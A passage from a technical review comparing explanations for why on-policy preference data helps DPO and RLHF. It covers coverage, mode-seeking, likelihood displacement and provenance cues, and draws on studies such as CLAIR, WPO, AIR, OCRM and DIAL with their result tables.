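Curci and colleagues report much worse results with delta learning. They took the prompts from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, had fixed pairs of models write new responses, and labelled the larger model's response as preferred. The original dataset, which used many models and an AI judge, raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average and also did worse on six other models, even though the policies learned to rank the training pairs much more accurately. This would happen if the policies had learned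 a shortcut for predicting the labels.

The two studies' results conflict even for closely related policies. Geng and colleagues raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0 using responses from a fixed pair of Qwen models, about the same as with the dataset made for it (54.8). Curci and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model and used responses from different pairs of models, and either difference could explain the conflict.

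The original dataset also differs from the fixed pairs in using a judge, so Curci and colleagues built another dataset from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always labeled the response from the higher tier as preferred. Compared with the average fixed pair, the gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen 2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen 1.5 4B. Mistral 7B did not improve.

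When more models write the responses, any one model's style predicts the label less well, which would explain these gains. But nine models also cover more kinds of response than two do, so better coverage could explain the gains equally well. Pairs written entirely by one unrelated model would help separate these explanations, because they remove the authorship cue without adding the variety that comes from using many models.

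## Experiments that separate the explanations

An experiment that separates the explanations must change one property of off-policy training and hold the rest fixed. The table lists four such changes and how much of the on-policy advantage each change should recover under each explanation. A dagger marks a prediction that none of the experiments below can test.

| Change to off-policy training | Coverage | Mode-seeking | Displacement | Provenance cues |
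|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated model writes both responses | part, if that model writes like the policy | little | little or none † | all |
| Mixed-generator pairs lose their cues | little † | little † | little, or a loss if the responses become more alike | all |
| Same text, with pairs weighted by policy probability | little | most | part | little |
| Preferred responses can't lose probability | little | little | most | little |

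Weighting existing preference pairs by their probability under the policy imitates on-policy training, where the responses the policy gives most often have the largest effect on updates. Weighting should therefore help a lot if the mode-seeking explanation is right, but only a little if the coverage explanation is right, because it adds no new comparisons. It should also limit squeezing, because it reduces the influence of improbable rejected responses.

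### Pairs from one unrelated model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on prompts in seven European languages. They made two versions of the preference data. EuroLLM wrote all the responses in one, and a smaller model, aya-3B, wrote all the responses in the other, so both responses in every pair came from the same model. In each version, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean.

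The table gives the change, in points, in EuroLLM's average score on tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and language. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained a separate model for each language, then one model on all seven.

| Test language | Separate models, own pairs | Separate models, aya-3B pairs | Joint model, own pairs | Joint model, aya-3B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
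| Dutch | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| French | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| German | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Italian | 3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but the differences are small. For the separate models, the whole gap comes from Italian, where nearly all of the gain comes from a 9.4-point jump on one knowledge test. Without Italian, both kinds of pairs give an average gain of about 0.2 points. For the joint model, leaving out Italian widens the gap from about 0.2 to 0.5 points.

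Quality could also explain the gap, since the reward model gave aya-3B's responses lower scores on average. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott argue that the source of the data matters, not its quality, because the effect appears whichever model supplies the off-policy data. But their only off-policy run trained EuroLLM, the larger model, on aya-3B's responses. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's better responses would have tested the claim. Low quality alone needn't prevent a gain, because delta learning improved policies with pairs from weaker models.

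The sampling temperatures also differed, at 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B. A lower temperature makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. The overall spread of scores was similar for the two models, but it includes differences between prompts, so it doesn't show how far apart the two responses in a pair were. The comparison also left out open-ended writing, where EuroLLM trained on its own pairs beat the original model in 54% to 58% of comparisons.

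*CROCO* has no mixed-generator condition, so it can't show whether removing cues helped. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) include one in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, on three datasets with the same prompts, labelled by the same preference model. The responses in one dataset came from the many models behind UltraFeedback, in another from Llama 3 8B Instruct alone, and in the third from Zephyr itself. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The second round started from the model already trained on UltraFeedback.

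| Source of both responses | First-round gain, length-adjusted | Second-round gain, length-adjusted | Unadjusted win rate after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool of models | 12.7 | 3.0 | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 37.0% |
| Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 | 36.9% |

In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs beat the pool's by 9.5 points, and Llama 3's pairs beat the pool's by 5.6. Pairs from one unrelated model therefore gave nearly 60% of the on-policy advantage, or all of it without the length adjustment.

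Provenance cues or quality could explain what the two single-generator datasets have in common. Sun, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's. The remaining four points fit any explanation in which closeness to the policy matters. In the first round, on-policy data had no advantage, and both single-generator datasets did much worse than the pool.

### Revising a response instead of replacing it

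D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, reduced the differences between the two responses in mixed-generator pairs. In their method, CLAIR, the policy writes a response and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one.

The experiment used four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, reviser and stronger model. Token overlap is the share of a pair's tokens that appear in both responses, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

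| Dataset | Preferred response | Rejected response | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | policy | policy | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy | UltraFeedback models | UltraFeedback models | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4 Turbo | policy | 24.4% | 1,607 |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | policy | 43.1% | 1,108 |

Two separate responses from the policy share nearly as many tokens as a response and its revision, so on-policy sampling removes many incidental differences without any editing.

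The next table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each cell gives results on the June 2024 questions followed by the August 2024 questions, averaged over 18 checkpoints from one training run. APO-zero and APO-down are variants of DPO that control the probability of the preferred response.

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
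| On-policy | 0.6 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| Off-policy | −0.7 / 2.9 | −2.0 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 3.5 |
| Stronger preferred | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −2.0 | −12.5 / 0.2 |
| CLAIR | −1.7 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |

One August figure is doubtful. The paper gives −4.85 as the best checkpoint's result for APO-zero on the stronger-preferred pairs, but this is worse than the average, and the best checkpoint can't be worse than the average.

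The most useful comparison is between the last two datasets. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and the policy wrote every rejected one, so authorship predicts the label perfectly. Revision only made the responses in each pair more alike, yet DPO scored 5.3 points higher on the June questions and 7.2 points higher on the August questions. Displacement probably doesn't explain the difference, because on held-out pairs from both datasets the preferred responses had low likelihoods, the rejected ones had high likelihoods, and training changed these likelihoods similarly.

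D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that the model learns from any difference between the two responses, and that more of the differences in CLAIR pairs concern quality. This fits the provenance account, but revision also removes differences that have nothing to do with provenance. Two independent answers from the same model can differ in structure, choice of examples or the points they cover. The revised responses also keep much of the policy's wording, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of provenance cues from the effect of closeness to the policy.

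DPO did not do clearly better with CLAIR's revised pairs than with on-policy pairs. CLAIR's strongest results came with APO-zero, whose best checkpoint gained 7.65 points on the June questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best length-adjusted gain was 7.6 points with on-policy pairs and 5.1 with CLAIR pairs.

### Controlling the preferred response's probability

APO-zero and APO-down test whether displacement causes the off-policy disadvantage. If $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, the two losses are

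$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more. If likelihood displacement were the main problem with off-policy data, training on that data with APO-zero should have helped and training with APO-down should have hurt.

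With off-policy data, APO-zero instead did worse than DPO, by 1.3 points on the June questions and 1.6 on the August questions, and APO-down did better than both. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had predicted this because models weaker than the policy wrote about 80% of the preferred responses, and making those responses more likely would make the policy worse.

CLAIR pairs gave the opposite result. APO-zero beat DPO by 4.6 and 1.6 points, and APO-down did badly. The preferred responses in these pairs were better than the policy's own. The two responses in each pair were also very similar, and Razin and colleagues expect the most displacement when that is so. Preventing displacement can therefore help a lot, but in this experiment it didn't make ordinary off-policy pairs more useful.

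Under DPO, the on-policy advantage was only 1.3 points on the June questions and slightly negative on the August ones. Averages over one run's checkpoints don't show how much repeated runs would differ, so these results are better evidence about the large contrasts in the table than about a one-point difference.

### Changing the weights but not the text

Weighted preference optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) leaves an off-policy dataset unchanged and multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight. The weight is derived from a hypothetical sampling procedure. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the pair is kept only if it already appears in the dataset with a label. Over many attempts, each pair in the dataset is sampled with a frequency proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so that product is the weight.

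The exact product is unusable for long responses because a few pairs would receive nearly all the weight. If one 100-token response has a log-probability of −60 and another has −150, the first is $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$, times as likely. Zhou and colleagues therefore base the weights on the average log-probability per token, which gives the two responses weights of 0.55 and 0.22, a ratio of 2.5. The average ranks responses of equal length correctly, but weighting by it no longer reproduces sampling from the policy.

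A further correction divides each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled at that position, $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$. The aim is to give the policy's own samples a weight of about 1, however confident the policy is. The correction is approximate. If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divisor is 0.82. The likelier token gets a weight of 1.10, the other gets 0.12, and the geometric average over samples is 0.88. The weights therefore favour predictable text over typical samples. Even so, with Mistral 7B as the policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.4% with the correction, compared with 22.0% with uncorrected weights and 20.6% with DPO.

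| Policy | Training data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B | policy and GPT-4 Turbo | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | policy and GPT-4 Turbo | 44.2% | 45.8% |

These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.7 points. Weighting on UltraFeedback closed 22% of the gap to DPO on the combined data for Mistral and 35% for Llama 3. These percentages don't measure how much of the on-policy gap weighting closed, because the combined dataset also includes GPT-4 Turbo's responses and new labels.

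Zhou and colleagues also applied WPO to purely on-policy pairs. For Llama 3, the on-policy pairs still beat weighted UltraFeedback pairs, so weighting did not remove all of their advantage. For Mistral, the weighted UltraFeedback pairs did slightly better. If the weights hardly affect training on the policy's own samples, as intended, then weighting removed any advantage that on-policy pairs had for Mistral under plain DPO.

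WPO reweights preference pairs without changing the responses, so a gain of four to six points is evidence that provenance cues aren't the whole explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because reweighting can also change how well authorship predicts the label. Suppose 80% of pairs compare GPT-4 with a weak model and have a weight of 0.2 each, while the other 20% compare two models that write like the policy and have a weight of 0.6 each. The second group then supplies 43% of the total weight instead of 20%, and authorship is harder to recognize in those pairs.

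Zhou and colleagues also weighted pairs by only one of the two responses. Using only the rejected response's probability gave about the same results as the full method, while using only the preferred response's probability usually did worse than plain DPO. Squeezing predicts this difference, but coverage and the basic mode-seeking argument don't explain why the rejected response would matter more. The weighting also reduces the downward push on a rejected response as training makes it less likely, because the pair's weight falls.

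### Mixed pairs that beat the policy's own

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best preference pairs combined one response from the policy, the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, with one from another model. For each prompt, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored eight responses from 0 to 9, four from the policy and four from other models in a pool of 17. Training on mixed pairs beat training on pairs of two policy responses by 2.56 points on average and pairs of two external responses by 1.38, so purely external pairs beat purely on-policy ones by about 1.2 points. Every condition had the same number of pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score gaps.

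The experiment contradicts the idea that mixed-generator pairs are inherently harmful. It doesn't test repeated sampling, because all the policy responses came from the starting model.

The mathematics of DPO suggests when they should do harm. Suppose models A and B each write one response, and a judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula without regard to authorship. With unlimited data, the lowest DPO loss then depends only on the reward gaps, and authorship cancels out. But if the dataset keeps only the pairs that A won, the policy with the lowest loss is

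$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\left(\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities with which the two models write $y$. The last factor favours text that is typical of A and untypical of B, whatever its quality. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that A is only 1.2 times as likely to write gets a factor of $1.2^{10}$, or about 6. When one model writes both responses, the factor is 1. Training on real data stops far from this optimum and can learn a cue before it learns quality, so judged pairs aren't automatically safe either.

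He and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison. They kept the mixture at half policy responses and half external ones, but took all the preferred responses from one source. The scores are averages over three benchmarks of chat and general ability.

| Mixed pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Either source can be preferred | 29.4 |
| The policy's response is always preferred | 23.4 |
| The external response is always preferred | 15.9 |

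Before preference training, the model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks. Always preferring the external response therefore removed the entire gain and left the model slightly below its starting score. *More is Less* found similar harm in safety training, but there the labels were assigned without regard to whether the policy's response was acceptable. Here a judge had scored every response, so wrong labels are a less likely explanation.

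He and colleagues also suspect that the model learned shortcuts, although they didn't measure any cues. Another possible cause is that the restricted datasets paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, so the score gaps may have been wider than in the ordinary mixture. In their separate experiment on gap size, training on pairs with gaps of four points or more gave results 5.4 points worse than training on pairs with gaps of two or three.

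Of the two restricted datasets, the one in which the policy's responses were always preferred worked better. This is harder to explain by squeezing, which should do more damage in that dataset because external rejected responses should be less probable under the policy than its own. A shortcut explains the result more easily, since "write like yourself" changes little, while "write unlike yourself" pushes the policy away from text it already writes well. WPO's finding in favour of probable rejected responses doesn't conflict with this explanation, because UltraFeedback's pool of models supplies both preferred and rejected responses.

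### Policies that learn little from their own responses

The pattern in Zephyr's first round also appeared elsewhere. Sun, Li and colleagues compared UltraFeedback pairs with on-policy pairs for five starting models. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the preference model chose the policy's response over one from UltraFeedback.

| Starting model | Gain from UltraFeedback pairs | Gain from own pairs | Policy's responses preferred |
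|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.1 | 9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 12.7 | 5.6 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.5 | −0.8 | 22% |

Llama 3 was the only model that gained more from its own pairs, and the only one whose responses usually beat the dataset's. Chance could explain some of the small differences for the three lowest models.

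Sun, Li and colleagues describe alignment as two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy writes few good responses and learns more from varied external data than from its own samples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it writes good responses often enough to learn from comparing them. After one round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's responses won 66% of comparisons, and pairs of its own responses became better training data than external pairs.

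To find the boundary, they imagine an ideal text distribution $\pi_G$ that gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, and ask whether the policy or the dataset is closer to it. They assume that each source considers its own responses more likely than the other's. The test then reduces to counting which source wins more comparisons. (The paper's printed formula for the score swaps the two counts, but the reported values fit only the share won by the policy.)

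The rule is practical, but it mostly measures quality, and it failed in one case. After a first round of training on its own pairs, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons, yet further training raised its win rate by 8.5 points with UltraFeedback pairs and by only 5.5 points with its own. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the on-policy pairs, which their score was supposed to detect.

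Fresh samples didn't help in *CROCO* either. On Danish tasks, training on stored pairs from EuroLLM raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while sampling new pairs during training left it within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suspect that the policy exploited errors in the reward model. The online run used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64 and covered one language, so the result is tentative.

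### Quality of the preferred responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. If that is right, a simpler explanation of when on-policy data works better is that a strong policy can produce good preferred responses itself, while a weak one needs them from elsewhere. The paper also argues that online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

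Some of the results above agree with this. He et al. compared pairs with similar score gaps and found that training on pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose preferred response scored at most 6 by 9.35 points. The higher-scoring pairs also had better rejected responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the preferred ones.

The stronger-preferred dataset is a clear exception. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its preferred responses, and supervised fine-tuning on them raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points on the June questions and 2.7 on the August ones. DPO with the same preferred responses lowered accuracy by 6.9 and 4.4 points. Since imitating the responses helped, the damage came from how DPO used the contrast between them and the rejected responses. Llama 3's pairs are another exception, since they were better than UltraFeedback's but helped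 Zephyr less in its first round.

### What each account has to add

The coverage explanation needs the least revision, since it already implies that a policy that rarely writes good responses needs external data. Zephyr's first round fits this well. Its answers initially averaged only 824 characters, and training lengthened them to 1,903 with UltraFeedback, compared with 1,278 with pairs of its own responses. Coverage also explains why adding external responses helped Tülu 3. It doesn't explain why the same mixture did so much worse when the preferred response always came from one source. Explaining that requires an account of what DPO learns from a biased comparison.

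The mode-seeking account has to include response quality, because concentrating quickly on responses the policy already gives helps only if some of them are good. For a policy like Phi-2, it may just make mediocre answers more frequent, which would explain a small loss.

The displacement explanation leaves out whether the preferred responses are better than what the policy already writes. If they are worse, a fall in their probability can be harmless or even useful, as APO-down's results on off-policy data suggest. Displacement alone also doesn't explain why external pairs would beat on-policy pairs, so explaining the Zephyr and Tülu 3 results also requires coverage or response quality.

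The provenance explanation works only if the harm from cues depends on the labels and can be smaller than the benefit of variety. The harm can be small when either source may win a comparison and large when the same source always wins. Even then, the explanation predicts only harm from mixing generators, so the gains from mixed pairs in *AIR* and in Zephyr's first round must come from something else.

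## Separately trained reward models

In RLHF, preference pairs train a reward model to score better responses higher, and they affect the policy only through that model. Likelihood displacement lowers the probability of preferred responses, and mode-seeking concentrates probability on the peaks of a target distribution. Neither can happen while the reward model trains, because it gives responses scores rather than probabilities and its loss has no target distribution. They can matter only later, when the policy trains on the scores.

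Unlike probabilities, a reward model's scores have no fixed total, so training can lower the scores of both responses in a pair, which is harmless in itself. Poor coverage can still make a reward model generalize badly. If an unseen response shares features with preferred ones, training raises its score whether or not it is good, and the policy may later learn to write it.

Coverage and provenance cues are the main rival explanations for how accurate a reward model is. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy in the standard way, as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. A reward model may rank pairs from its own dataset well but pairs from the policy badly, and RLHF depends on how well it ranks the policy's pairs.

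### The shift from training responses to the policy's responses

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a coverage coefficient to measure the distribution shift between a reward model's training responses and those of the current policy. Let $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and $D_\theta$ the distribution of prompts and responses when the current policy answers. The chi-square coverage coefficient is

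$$C(\theta) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\|D_{\mathrm{train}})} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta(x,y)}{D_{\mathrm{train}}(x,y)}\right)^2\right]}$$

The coefficient $C(\theta)$ equals 1 when the policy's distribution of responses matches the training distribution, and grows when the policy often gives responses that are rare in the training data. If $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the training distribution, then the RLHF objective under the learned reward differs from the objective under the true reward by at most $C(\theta)\sqrt{L}$.

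Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, and the policy gives each half the time. The table shows the coefficient for different frequencies of the rarer response in the training data. The last column assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a root mean squared error of 0.1.

| Share of the rarer response in training | Largest probability ratio | Chi-square coefficient | Bound on the error |
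|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 15.8 | 1.58 |

In the third row, for example, the squares add up to 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01 = 25.25, whose square root is 5.02. A reward model can come very close to this bound. If it scores the common response correctly and gives the rare one a 1 instead of a 0, its root mean squared error in training is √0.01 = 0.1. The policy gives the rare response half the time, so the average error on its responses is 0.5. The bound in the last row is useless, because an average error can't exceed 1 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

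The coefficient grows more slowly than the largest ratio used in the earlier coverage theorems, but it is still very large for language models. If the prompts stay the same, it is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the policy's average reverse KL from the training distribution. With a KL of 20, the coefficient is at least 22,000. The bound therefore shows which changes make a reward model less reliable, but it can't predict by how much.

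Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into two factors, one for a change of prompts and one for a change of policy. If half of the labelled prompts are about code but users ask about code 80% of the time, the prompt factor is √(0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5) ≈ 1.17. Sampling new responses from the policy on the old prompts would leave that factor unchanged. The theory gives two ways to improve the reward model, comparisons on more relevant prompts and comparisons of responses closer to the policy's, but no rule for dividing a labelling budget between them.

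### Reweighting old comparisons

If shift is the problem, a developer could try to correct for it without collecting any new text. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Their method, OCRM, multiplies the reward model's loss on each pair by

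$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model that wrote the data and $\pi$ is the current policy.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A simple reward model scores a response by multiplying its length by a single number. Each training pair compares either two short responses or two long ones, and the responses in a pair always differ in length by one unit. The current policy writes any given short response a third as often as the initial model does, and any given long one three times as often.

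| Pair | Longer response wins | Share of training pairs | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short responses | 80% | 90% | 1/9 | 10% |
| Two long responses | 30% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

Without weights, the longer response wins 75% of the time overall, and the reward model learns to add 1.10 points per unit of length. With weights, the longer response wins 35% of the time, and the reward model learns to subtract 0.62 points per unit. The rule learned with weights is better for the current policy, although the pairs and labels are the same.

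This example works because the reward model is too simple to learn both rules. A model that could represent the true reward exactly would learn both from enough data and wouldn't need weights. Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models can't do this, and they show that ordinary RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data. Weights have a drawback when data is limited, because a few pairs can dominate the loss. The error bound for OCRM is proportional to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 9 requires 81 times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

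In the language experiments, a fine-tuned model wrote both responses in about 278,000 pairs, and a strong existing reward model labelled them in place of people. Ackermann and colleagues trained a new reward model on these pairs and used it to train the policy. After every 100,000 training samples, they computed new weights, retrained the reward model on the same pairs, and continued training the policy. Each time, they also made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty.

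The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset, as judged by the labelling model. The Pythia 6.9B results come from GRPO training, and the others from PPO. Only the first row is an average over several runs.

| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, one retraining | OCRM, two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
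| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat standard reinforcement learning in every comparison, by about 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate for summaries was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with OCRM after two retrainings.

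Provenance cues can't explain these gains. One model wrote both responses in every pair, so the original data had no authorship cue, and OCRM changed neither the text nor the labels. The result is therefore evidence that distribution shift matters, but its strength depends on how much of the gain came from the importance weights.

The weights may have contributed little. In a separate single run with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two, so correcting the reward model added 1.1 to 4.2 points. A weaker KL penalty alone did not match the full method. The ablations didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which might also have helped, because a retrained model makes somewhat different mistakes and switching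 to it could stop the policy from exploiting the old one's mistakes.

The weights in the main experiments were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues capped the raw ratios at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. The maximum weight was therefore about 1.002, and a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely still had a weight of about 0.90. Removing the cap and increasing the exponent to 0.03 made the weights far more unequal. The win rate was then 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the original setting and 64.4% for PPO. If the weights were responsible for most of the gain, this change should probably have had a clearer effect.

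A small simulation gives cleaner evidence. The responses were points on a plane, the reward model was a tiny network, and the weights were neither limited nor flattened. The reward model ranked the initial policy's samples well, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved. Retraining it with the weights made it accurate again near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum after three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. Ackermann and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy only in this simulation, so their language experiments show that the policies improved, but not directly that the reward models ranked the policies' responses better.

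New text can also be worse than old text if it is poorly labelled. One baseline sampled ten responses to each prompt from the policy, grouped them by meaning, and treated a response from the largest group as preferred. Retraining the reward model on these pairs gave an average win rate of 57.1% on summaries with Pythia 1B, compared with 62.9% for PPO with the original reward model. However, the baseline's results varied widely between runs.

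OCRM needs the probability of every response under the model that wrote it. Many public datasets contain text from people or from models that are no longer available, so OCRM can't use them without modification, and nobody has tried it on the kind of mixed-generator data where provenance cues would matter most. WPO doesn't need these probabilities because it weights pairs by the policy's probability alone, but it corrects for the shift exactly only if the original model gave all responses equal probability.

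### Adapting to unlabelled responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses new responses from the policy but no new labels. Its method, DIAL, adds two outputs to a language model. One is a reward score, trained on the old preference pairs. The other is a critic, trained to tell the old responses from the new ones using the model's internal representations. The language model is trained against the critic, so that its representations of old and new responses become hard to tell apart. If that works, what the reward score learned from the old responses should also apply to the new ones.

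A test of DIAL used PPO with Gemma 2B and 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse. Many sound dangerous but are safe, such as how to kill a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, the policy wrote one new response to each, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three runs, the policy chose correctly between answering and refusing more often than a policy trained with a fixed reward model, and it improved faster. It also did better on held-out prompts.

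Distribution shift could explain this result, but so could provenance cues. The critic is trained to distinguish the old responses from the policy's using any difference between them, and writing style is an obvious candidate. Training against the critic may therefore correct for the shift, remove features of authorship from the representation, or both.

Another experiment shows that the same method can weaken a false rule. Wu and Choudhury planted one in a reward model by training it to find the odd item out in lists of five foods. In the training data, four items always came from one category, such as fruit, and the fifth from another. The intended rule is to choose the odd item, but "choose whatever isn't fruit" works just as well on this data. They then tested the model on lists in which four items came from a different category, such as snacks. On these lists, the false rule excludes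 the correct answer if the odd item is a fruit and otherwise can't distinguish between the five items, so it should be right about 15% of the time.

Reward models trained on only one category and tested on another averaged 31.8% accuracy across the 20 combinations, compared with 20% for random guessing. With DIAL and unlabelled lists from the test category, the average was 55.9%, and accuracy rose in every combination. The models trained without DIAL had evidently learned some of the intended rule, since they did better than random guessing on average. They did best between fruits and vegetables, with 64.9% in one direction and 70.8% in the other, and DIAL helped least for that pair.

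The planted rule resembles a provenance cue because it predicts the training labels perfectly but fails on candidates from another source. An improvement from adapting a reward model to new responses therefore doesn't show whether the model originally failed because its training data lacked coverage or because it had learned a shortcut.

DIAL can also match the wrong things. In Wu and Choudhury's example, a model trains on lists where the correct answer is a vegetable among fruits, then adapts to lists where it is a fruit among vegetables. It could make fruits and vegetables look alike to the critic and still keep the rule "not fruit". Similarly, if one author wrote all the preferred responses and another all the rejected ones, DIAL could spread the policy's responses evenly over both authors' regions without putting the better ones on the preferred side.

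### Reward models and policies from the same family

Benchmark results also suggest that a reward model's accuracy on other models' text doesn't guarantee a good policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The responses came from 20 models and from people. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with how well reward models picked the best of several samples, but were a useful but weaker guide to PPO results.

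Malik and colleagues found that PPO can produce a much worse policy when the policy and the reward model don't descend from the same base model. They advise against simply choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score.

The finding concerns which model a developer turns into a reward model, not which model wrote the training pairs. A reward model built from the policy's own base model could learn from many other models' responses, and one from another family could learn entirely from the policy's responses. The finding therefore doesn't test the effect of using pairs from a single generator. It would fit distribution shift, though, if a reward model represents text more accurately when the text resembles what its own base model would write. The finding also means that Ackermann and colleagues' results may not carry over to reward models from another family, because they started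 nearly all their reward models from the same fine-tuned model as the policy.

### When a cue looks like distribution shift

A reward model that relies on authorship can appear to suffer from distribution shift. Suppose models A and B each write one response to every prompt, and A's response wins 80% of the time. A reward model that has learned only to recognize A's writing is right on 80% of held-out pairs. If the policy is a copy of A, the reward model must compare two responses in A's style during RLHF. It gives them the same score, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

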